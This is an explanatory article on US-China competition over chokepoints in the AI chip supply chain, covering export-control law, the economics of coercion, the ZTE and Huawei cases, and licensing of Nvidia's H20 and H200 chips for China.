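# Competition between the United States and China over chokepoints in the AI supply chain

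## The layers of the AI supply chain and the laws used to control them

Part of the competition between the United States and China to lead in artificial intelligence is over the inputs that AI systems need. A chatbot runs on specialised chips, which depend on refined minerals, precision machines, design software, memory and electricity. A handful of firms or countries dominate several of these. An input is a chokepoint when it has few suppliers and no easy substitute, because a government with authority over the suppliers can then cut off a rival. Both countries do this mainly through export controls, which are laws that forbid companies to ship certain goods, software or know-how without a government licence.

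Analysts often call the layers, from minerals to models and applications, the AI stack. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a layer-by-layer study from 2026, rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy. It rates the United States and its partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union, as ahead in semiconductors and cloud computing. These partners matter because American companies make only some of the inputs that the American government wants to control.

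### From ore to chatbot

An AI processor is a chip for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend. Its production starts with quartz, which refiners turn into very pure silicon. Crystal growers melt the silicon and draw out a single large crystal, and saws cut the crystal into thin discs called wafers. The supply chain also needs other minerals. For example, makers of chip factory equipment need tungsten, molybdenum and rare-earth magnets. China mines many of these minerals, but it has a stronger position in refining them.

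Meanwhile, a design company draws up the circuit. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software because nobody can place billions of transistors by hand. Design companies also commonly license ready-made circuit blocks from firms such as Britain's Arm. A mask maker then transfers the pattern for each layer of the chip onto a photomask, a plate that works like a stencil.

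The design and the wafer meet at a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, describes the main steps, which the foundry repeats for layer after layer:

1. Deposition: a machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. Lithography: another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, photoresist, and a scanner prints the circuit pattern on it with light shone through the photomask.
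3. Etching and cleaning: gases or liquids carve the pattern into the film and remove the leftovers.

At some layers, ion implanters also fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. After the last layer, the foundry tests the chips. The share that work is called the yield, and it largely determines what each working chip costs.

Some less well-known chipmaking machines come from as few suppliers as lithography machines do. By Lin's figures, two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, and American firms made 90% of the tools for rapid heating. Lin's data date from about 2021 and are probably most out of date for China. Rhodium Group estimates that foreign toolmakers still hold roughly three quarters of the Chinese market. But in late 2025 the Chinese firm Naura overtook Tokyo Electron and America's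 KLA there in sales of machines other than lithography.

A finished processor also needs fast access to data, so a packaging plant mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which ordinary memory chips cannot replace. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), China's CXMT had 10% of the market for DRAM, the general type of working memory, in the second quarter of 2026, but it is not listed among the HBM suppliers. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC does much of the most advanced packaging itself, using a process called CoWoS. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, puts its capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month. China is well placed in simpler packaging, where MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists China's JCET as one of three dominant firms.

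Assemblers build the packaged processors into servers, and operators install racks of servers in data centres. One rack of AI processors can need dozens of times as much optical fibre as a conventional rack, and the core of that fibre contains germanium, a mineral from the bottom of the chain. Data centres also need large amounts of electricity. Rhodium Group projects that China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware by 2030, more than double the projected American capacity. Huawei's flagship system uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so with Huawei's systems that capacity would be equivalent to about 110 gigawatts. Finally, developers such as OpenAI or China's DeepSeek train models in these data centres and offer them to the public as chatbots.

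AI orders have made the foundry stage grow very quickly. Counterpoint Research reports that sales by pure-play foundries rose 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The leading suppliers at each stage are these:

| Layer | Leading firms | Market share and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined minerals | China Northern Rare Earth (China) | China leads refining of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and has 79% of germanium production (2026 report) | Rhodium Group |
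| Wafers, chemicals and masks | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan); Photronics (US) | Advanced photomasks: Japan 53%, US 40%, Taiwan 7% (about 2021) | Lin |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | US 96% (about 2021) | Lin |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) | Extreme ultraviolet: ASML 100%. Most advanced deep ultraviolet: ASML 91%, Nikon 9% (about 2021) | Lin |
| Deposition and etching machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Plasma deposition: the two US firms 91%. Etching of conductors: the same two 84% (about 2021) | Lin |
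| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 75%, 6% and 5% (third quarter of 2026) | Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18%, rounded (second quarter of 2026) | Counterpoint Research |
| Packaging and testing | ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US); JCET (China) | China 25%, US 20%, others 55% (undated estimate) | MacroPolo |
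| Servers and data centres | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan) as assemblers; Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) and Alibaba (China) as operators | World AI computing capacity: US 75%, China 15% (April 2025, estimate by Epoch AI) | Rhodium Group |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (US); DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba (China) | No standard measure: revenue, users and downloads give different rankings | |

TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts it at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, within a percentage point of Counterpoint Research's figure for the same quarter. Zeng expects 44% for the year, but of a much wider market that also includes companies that manufacture their own designs. Revenue shares are a poor guide for AI because they mix advanced chips with cheap, older ones. Factory capacity is a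 better guide. According to Rhodium Group, TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation is over 11 times the combined 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei. (Smaller numbers of nanometres mean newer generations.) TSMC's rivals outside China include Intel and Samsung, which both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

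The typical AI processor has an American designer, a Taiwanese manufacturer and Korean memory, and is made using Dutch equipment. An American law that applied only to goods exported from the United States would not cover most of this supply chain.

### How American export law works

The relevant American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a company needs no licence unless the regulations specifically require one.

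Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS gives each sensitive item a code on its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI processors above certain performance thresholds have the code 3A090, and sending one to China requires a licence. BIS puts China in a group of countries under an American arms embargo. It treats Hong Kong as part of China and applies the same chip controls to Macau.

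**Presumption of denial and case-by-case review.** BIS can still approve exports that require a licence. It publishes how officials will review applications, and in practice this often matters more than the requirement itself. Under a presumption of approval, applicants can expect to receive a licence. Under a presumption of denial, officials will refuse unless the applicant has an unusually good argument. Under case-by-case review, officials can decide either way on the facts.

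US export rules can treat the same product differently depending on who receives it and where it ships from. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the text of the rules as of June 2026, sets a presumption of approval for HBM going to a factory in China if the factory's owner is headquartered in, for example, South Korea, and a presumption of denial if the factory is Chinese-owned. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an Nvidia H200 shipped from the United States to a customer in China gets case-by-case review if the exporter meets conditions on American supply, security and independent testing. The same chip shipped to China from a third country faces a presumption of denial.

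The **Entity List** names particular buyers. BIS can add an organisation when it has reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the organisation is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, generally decides.

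Each entry on the Entity List specifies which items suppliers need a licence for and how BIS will review applications. The requirement may cover everything under American jurisdiction, including goods that anyone else could buy freely. BIS also withdraws nearly all the standing exemptions that exporters otherwise rely on. Legally, the list adds a licence requirement, and BIS does grant licences, but a presumption of denial makes it close to the blacklist people often call it.

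Subsidiaries are a weak point in these controls. A BIS rule would extend each entry to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

**The de minimis rule.** American export law applies to anything located in the United States and to American-made goods wherever they are. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out two further ways a foreign product can come under the law. The simpler one depends on the product's controlled American content, meaning the parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination. The exporter divides the value of this content by the value of the whole product. For most destinations, including China, the product stays outside American law if the result is 25% or less. For a few embargoed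 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%.

If a German machine priced at $10 million contains $2 million of controlled American parts, the controlled share is 20%, and its maker can ship it to China without US permission. If those parts are worth $3 million, the share is 30%, and the whole machine falls under the EAR, including its German parts.

For some products the limit is zero. Certain advanced chipmaking machines come under the EAR when they go to China if they contain even one American chip of a specified type. BIS makes exceptions for exporters in countries with equivalent controls, which gives allies a reason to adopt such controls.

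**The foreign direct product rule.** A foreign item can also come under the EAR because of how it was made, even if it has no American content. This can happen if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant where a major component is itself such a direct product. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

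That description would fit an enormous number of goods, so each version of the rule has further conditions, all of which must be met. There are about ten versions, covering subjects such as military items, Russia and supercomputers. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* divides each version into the American technology or plant used, the foreign product made, and the destination or buyer. The most important version for AI is the advanced computing one, which covers processors with the code 3A090 and related computers, going anywhere in the world. Other versions apply to particular Entity List entries, which BIS marks with a footnote.

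### A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer

Suppose a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List designs an AI processor and asks TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make it and ship it to Shanghai. The chip never passes through the United States, and it has no American parts, so the de minimis calculation gives zero. TSMC can still need an American licence, for the following reasons.

1. TSMC's production lines include machines from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. These are essential equipment and products of American technology. One of them is enough to satisfy the plant condition.
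2. The chip has to fall within the product category. BIS presumes that it does. Foundries must treat any logic chip from roughly the 16-nanometre generation onwards as a controlled data-centre processor unless they can show otherwise. Since 19 November 2026 they have had fewer ways to show it for designers whom BIS has not approved, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
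3. The advanced computing version covers every destination in the world. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR.
4. The destination is China, so the shipment needs a licence.
5. The chip would leave from Taiwan, so BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

If the Chinese company instead wanted a simple chip that controls a battery, step 2 would fail and TSMC could ship it freely. If the customer were Huawei, TSMC would need a licence even for that chip, because Huawei's Entity List entry carries a footnote that triggers a broader version of the rule, covering practically any chip from such a plant. The first company could not avoid the presumption of denial by having its AI processors delivered to a subsidiary abroad, because BIS applies it to firms with a Chinese parent wherever they are.

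A Taiwanese company would obey US export controls partly because BIS can fine foreign violators and bar others from supplying them with anything subject to the EAR. A foundry that depends on American machines, spare parts and software could not run for long under such a ban.

### China's matching powers

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020 and gave the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) similar tools. The ministry keeps a list of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and exporters need a licence to send them abroad. It can also temporarily control unlisted items for up to two years at a time. Exporters need a licence for unlisted goods if they know, or the ministry tells them, that a shipment could endanger national security. Much as BIS does, MOFCOM sometimes announces in advance that it will refuse licences "in principle"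 for some buyers or uses and review others case by case.

The law makes retaliation an explicit purpose of the Chinese system. One article, which has no direct American counterpart, allows China to take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests.

MOFCOM has two lists for restricting named buyers. Its export control list is the closer match to the American Entity List. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the ministry added 16 American organisations to this list in April 2025 and prohibited the export of dual-use items to them, though exporters can apply for a licence. The unreliable entity list rests on separate regulations and imposes broader restrictions. The American Entity List restricts what a company can buy, whereas the measures in Xinhua's *China extends suspension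 of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) bar 11 American firms from importing from China, exporting to it or making new investments there. MOFCOM has suspended both sets of measures, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026.

The Chinese law can also hold foreigners outside China liable. In October 2025, MOFCOM announced its own foreign-product rule, which it then postponed. Rhodium Group puts the rule's threshold for magnets and goods made from them at 0.1% Chinese content from certain rare earths, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%.

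## Why governments look for chokepoints, and what makes one effective

A licence requirement hurts a rival only if the rival cannot easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Political scientists have studied which firms sit at the centre of world trade and which governments have authority over them. Economists have tried to calculate what a buyer loses when a supplier stops selling.

### Networks with few hubs

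*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gave the subject the name it usually goes by. It argues that as global economic networks grow, a few hubs tend to end up handling most of the traffic, partly because newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections. One of its main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without it would have struggled to do business abroad.

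The banks built SWIFT to save money, but any government with authority over a hub like this also gains two kinds of power. It can read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. American intelligence agencies could collect data from American internet companies, but the US government had no legal means of forcing those companies to cut off foreign countries. With SWIFT, the United States and its European allies could both collect data and cut countries off, as long as they agreed. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, is sold by too many countries for any single government to easily shut a buyer out.

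The chip industry also has few hubs, largely because of enormous development costs and decades of accumulated know-how rather than network effects. BIS and MOFCOM provide the legal means to restrict exports, and licensing gives them a little of the panopticon effect, because applicants have to disclose what they want to ship and to whom. In minerals, the hub is a country rather than a firm. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that a country with a near-monopoly on refining exercises its power through export licences, not prices.

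### What losing an input costs

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) uses a standard model of production to work out how much damage a cut-off would do, which counting hubs does not show. In the model, a target gives in only if refusing would hurt it more than complying. The loss from a cut-off is therefore the most that anyone can demand in exchange for not imposing it.

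The loss is larger when the input takes up a larger share of costs (s) and smaller when there are good substitutes. Economists measure how good the substitutes are with the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ is 4, a 1% rise in the relative price of one input leads buyers to use about 4% less of it relative to the others. When σ is above 1, losing the input altogether multiplies the cost of producing one unit by:

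(1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

If the input makes up 10% of costs, 1 − s is 0.9. With poor substitutes (σ = 1.5), the exponent is −2 and the result is about 1.23, so the product costs about 23% more to make. With good substitutes (σ = 4), the exponent is −1/3 and the increase is under 4%.

When σ is 1 or less, the producer in the model cannot make anything without the input, however little it costs. Many inputs in the AI stack are nearly this essential in the short run. A chip factory spends only a small part of its budget on photoresist but cannot print a circuit pattern without it. An input's price and sales figures are therefore a poor guide to its value as a chokepoint.

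The same arithmetic explains why a near-monopoly is so much more useful than a large market share. At σ = 2, losing a country that accounts for 95% of a buyer's spending on an input makes that input 20 times as expensive, while losing one that accounts for 85% makes it about 7 times as expensive. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, conclude that an alternative provider with even 10% of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure.

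These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts for China, because the model describes a small economy that can buy unlimited substitutes at unchanged prices. China is a huge buyer, and a supplier with a tenth of the market could not serve it immediately without raising prices. But large economies also make more of what they need at home, which leaves less for a foreign government to cut off, and they can retaliate. *International Power* (2025) finds that leverage depends on the same two factors, but it allows for retaliation by the target, so leverage comes from how unequally the two sides depend on each other.

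### Why the cost falls over time

A factory that loses a supplier has almost no alternatives at first. Within months its engineers can test another supplier's product or adapt their own design, and within years somebody can build a new plant. This means σ grows with time, so the same ban could cause the 23% increase in its first year and the 4% increase in its tenth.

A ban speeds up the development of substitutes because it gives domestic suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought a better foreign product. The target may start looking for substitutes before any ban. Before the First World War, Britain had a near-monopoly on the communications that international trade depended on, and Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless. Russia built up its own payment system after it seized Crimea in 2014. Clayton and colleagues think this helps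 explain why the sweeping financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), by the same three economists, therefore argues that a dominant country can gain by committing to use its power sparingly, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. This is good advice for a government that wants concessions, because it gains most when its threats work without being carried out. It is less useful to a government that wants to keep a technology from a rival, because that government benefits only while a ban is in place. The United States used its controls for both purposes within about two years, against two Chinese companies.

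### ZTE and Huawei, 2018–2020

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, reached a settlement with BIS over illegal re-exports of American equipment to Iran and other prohibited destinations. As part of the settlement, BIS suspended its heaviest penalty, an order denying ZTE access to American exports. BIS then learned that ZTE had paid bonuses to many of the employees responsible instead of disciplining them, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018.

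American companies could no longer sell ZTE even off-the-shelf components and software. The order threatened to put the company out of business, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). In May President Trump announced that he had told the Commerce Department to help get ZTE "back into business", as International Trade Insights' *Commerce Strikes Deal with Chinese Telecom Company ZTE* (2018) reports. In June ZTE agreed to replace its entire management and accept compliance monitors for ten years. The ban ended after ZTE also paid a $1 billion penalty and placed another $400 million in escrow, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

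This episode fits the economists' model well. ZTE could not replace its American parts within weeks, so it accepted terms it would otherwise have refused.

The measures against Huawei, a larger Chinese competitor of ZTE, did not lead to such a deal. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Under the de minimis rule, foreign factories could still supply it with many products, and TSMC kept making chips that Huawei had designed. BIS closed this gap in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's own designs in May and to nearly all other chips in August. Huawei lost access to American semiconductors in mid-September, the South China Morning Post reported.

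### China's list of 35 technologies and Xi's speech

The ZTE ban prompted a public review of China's technological weaknesses. *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under China's science ministry, published 35 articles, each about a technology that China could not make well enough or in sufficient quantity. The series ran from April to July 2018, according to The Register's *Revealed*, starting in the month of the ban.

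CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), the Georgetown University research centre's translation of an official summary, lists lithography machines first. The best Chinese machines had a precision of 90 nanometres, which the summary compares to the level of a 2004 Pentium 4 processor, while foreign ones had reached "a dozen or so". Chips come second, under a headline about ZTE. The list also includes design software and photoresists, along with many items that have little to do with computing, such as bearing steel and cutters for maintaining railway track.

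Many Chinese manufacturers contributed to the problem by buying vital components from trusted foreign suppliers because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, CSET found in its analysis of the original articles. The American bans gave them a reason to reconsider, since a slightly worse Chinese part is better than an excellent foreign one that may stop arriving. The Chinese government also set up a national system to protect technology firms, and its main science funding body started an emergency project on the "chokepoint problem", according to the newsletter The Asymmetric.

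Xi Jinping gave the fullest statement of Chinese strategy in a speech to a Communist Party commission on the economy on 10 April 2020. The text, *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development* (2020), contains two main instructions on supply chains. The first is defensive. China should try to have at least one alternative source for every important product and be able to rely on domestic supply in fields that affect national security. The second is to make foreign production chains depend more on China by extending its lead in industries such as high-speed rail, electrical equipment and communications equipment.

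Xi said the purpose of increasing this dependence was to deter foreigners from deliberately cutting off China's supplies, and to be able to retaliate if they did. One English translation garbles the passage, making Xi seem to propose cutting off foreigners. But China could not carry out its threat to retaliate without the ability to cut them off. Elsewhere in the speech, Xi opposed the "weaponization" of supply chains.

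Later policy has followed both instructions. MERICS (2024), a German institute for research on China, judged that Beijing appeared intent on monitoring and limiting foreign access to technologies in which Chinese companies were moving ahead. On the defensive side, the Party's October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve self-sufficiency along the whole supply chain in semiconductors and other basic technologies (Goodrich, 2025, *Beijing Calls for "Extraordinary Measures" to Boost Tech Self-Sufficiency*).

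### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in American doctrine in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in the most important ones, such as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later, BIS issued its first broad controls on AI processors and chipmaking equipment for China.

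The old approach let a rival buy older technology, which kept it as a customer and made its own research less urgent. The new approach gave up that advantage in the hope of a larger technological gap. Two years earlier, Singleton (2020), a former American diplomat, had warned that export bans were working in the short term but that Beijing was determined to speed up its search for substitutes. He questioned whether a strategy built largely on regulation could work in the long term, and criticised Washington for having no industrial policy to go with it. Washington had since adopted one in the CHIPS Act, which Biden signed the month before Sullivan's speech and which provided $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research.

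Sullivan also called export controls a potential "new strategic asset" and cited Russia, which he said had resorted to using dishwasher chips in military equipment. This is compatible with Clayton and colleagues' more sceptical reading of the Russian case, because Russia had spent eight years preparing for financial sanctions but still had no good substitute for foreign chips. Sullivan was speaking, though, only months after the controls began, when substitutes are at their worst. China also has a far larger electronics industry than Russia, so its response is harder to predict from Russia's.

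### Allies, smugglers and lost sales

The theory works best when one government has complete control over a product, which is rare in the AI supply chain. The United States needs the consent of the Netherlands and Japan to keep lithography machines from China, and neither has agreed to everything it asked for. In the example with σ = 2, even an ally with only 10% of the supply can reduce the price increase from 20-fold to about 7-fold by refusing to join a ban. Farrell and Newman thought that America's European allies were better placed than China or Russia to weaken American power over economic networks, because the allies controlled some of the hubs or could credibly build their own.

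Smuggling lets the target of a ban still get the input at a higher price, so the model in Clayton and colleagues can represent a ban that only some sellers obey as a tax. In the earlier example of an input that makes up 10% of costs and has poor substitutes, production costs would rise by about 4% instead of 23% if smugglers could supply as much as the buyer wanted at a 50% markup. Processors are easier to smuggle than lithography machines, which are huge and need regular service from the manufacturer.

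It is hard to tell how well companies comply. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Western firms mostly reported obeying American demands to reduce sales of certain technologies to China. This is weak evidence about evasion, since a company breaking the law would be unlikely to tell its investors. They also found that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by spending more on domestic research and development. That fits the prediction that a ban encourages substitutes, although spending on research does not guarantee a working product.

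The country that imposes a ban also loses sales. Its companies have to find other buyers, perhaps at lower prices, and a target that knows this may doubt that the government will carry out its threat. A government that makes many threats has a reason to carry out even the costly ones, because backing down would weaken the others. The lost sales are a particular problem for American chip designers, because Chinese sales help pay for their next generation of processors and the customers they give up become customers for Huawei.

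## AI processors: what the United States will sell and what China will buy

American policy on AI processors has changed direction several times since 2022. BIS first blocked Nvidia's best chips, then the slower versions that Nvidia designed for China. In 2026 it began licensing the H200, which is more than six times as fast as a chip it had blocked the year before. By then Chinese officials were limiting how many H200s their own companies could buy.

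### The 2022 rule and the chips designed around it

In late August 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent notices to Nvidia and its competitor AMD limiting some of their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). On 7 October BIS followed with a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. BIS said it wanted to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

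A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for interconnect, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS set the interconnect threshold at 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave chips idle. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre chip, exceeded the speed threshold by 4% and met the interconnect threshold exactly.

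Nvidia slowed the connections between its processors to make versions it could legally sell in China. The A800 was an A100 with its interconnect limited to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was the newer H100 with its interconnect cut from 900 to 400. Neither lost any of the computing speed that mattered most for AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that hid much of the delay from the slower connections.

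In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect test. Its new rule (BIS, 2023) relied on a chip's computing speed and its computing speed per unit of area. The rule banned the A800 and H800 and extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries besides China. A member of Congress had passed on a company's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that disadvantage American companies, but it still tightened the rule.

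### How BIS measures a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip supports several number formats, BIS uses the format that gives the highest TPP.

Nvidia's H20, for example, does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 148 × 16 = 2,368. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and 296 × 8 is also 2,368. Multiplying by the bit length means a company gains nothing by quoting a chip's speed in a longer or shorter number format.

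The table applies this formula to the makers' published speeds. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China under the 2023 rule. In January 2026, BIS added a ceiling of 21,000. It will consider licensing chips below that ceiling and will presumptively refuse the rest.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Share of 4,800 threshold | Share of 21,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
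| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49% | 11% |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 104% | 24% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 330% | 75% |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 436% | 99.6% |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 750% | 171% |

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A designer could divide an A100 into three smaller chips with a TPP of 1,664 each, and a customer could connect them on a circuit board. BIS therefore also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. The three smaller chips would have the same density, so they would still fall under the 2023 rule, which covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

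A lower tier of controls covers mid-range data-centre chips. It starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 if the chip's performance density is at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, falls just below the TPP threshold in the first case and the density threshold in the second.

### The H20: banned, allowed, then unwanted

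Nvidia had again designed a chip to fit the rules, and BIS had again left a gap in them, this time by not limiting memory bandwidth. The H20 calculates slowly, but it can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. This helps greatly with inference, which means running a trained model. To produce each word of an answer, a processor has to read much of the model from memory, so it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

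In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered other chips with the same memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and components it could no longer use.

The ban on H20 sales to China lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences, and in August Trump said the company would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best chips.

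Chinese officials were already trying to avoid that. At the end of July 2025, the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in September they reportedly told the largest ones to stop ordering the RTX 6000D, a weaker Nvidia card. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

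### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

The United States next offered a much better chip, the H200. In December 2025, weeks after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but faster memory.

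The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% on H200 chips bound for China as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, pays the tariff, and then sends them to China. This route also fits the licensing rule that BIS issued on 15 January 2026, which offers case-by-case review only for shipments from the United States.

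To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit addresses the weakness that the H20 had exposed. The H200, at 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well below it. AMD's MI325X, at 6,000, is just below both limits, and Nvidia's B200 exceeds both. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design another chip for China that falls just below the limits.

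The exporter has to meet several further conditions:

- **Volume.** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **American supply.** Exports must not delay any American order, or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has to check the chips there before they leave. It may test a sample from each batch.
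- **Customers.** The buyer has to screen its own users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The volume cap still permits large sales to China. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them, according to a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD could ship all the approved chips within the cap once American customers had received about 1.76 million of the same products. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies that the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

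### Beijing's import limits

Every Chinese purchase of Nvidia's H200 chips required approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, as well as an American licence. Hardly any of the chips reached China until August 2026, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

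Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there by early November, according to Reuters sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips had already arrived. But Hong Kong is a poor place to use them because they need so much power. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would draw up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

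The limits still allowed some purchases. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, with total approvals of perhaps under 200,000 chips. For inference, the government wanted them to use Chinese processors first. This rationing follows the defensive half of Xi's 2020 instructions fairly closely, in that companies may import what China cannot yet replace but should leave the rest of the market to domestic suppliers.

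The companies themselves clearly wanted more chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for sale to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

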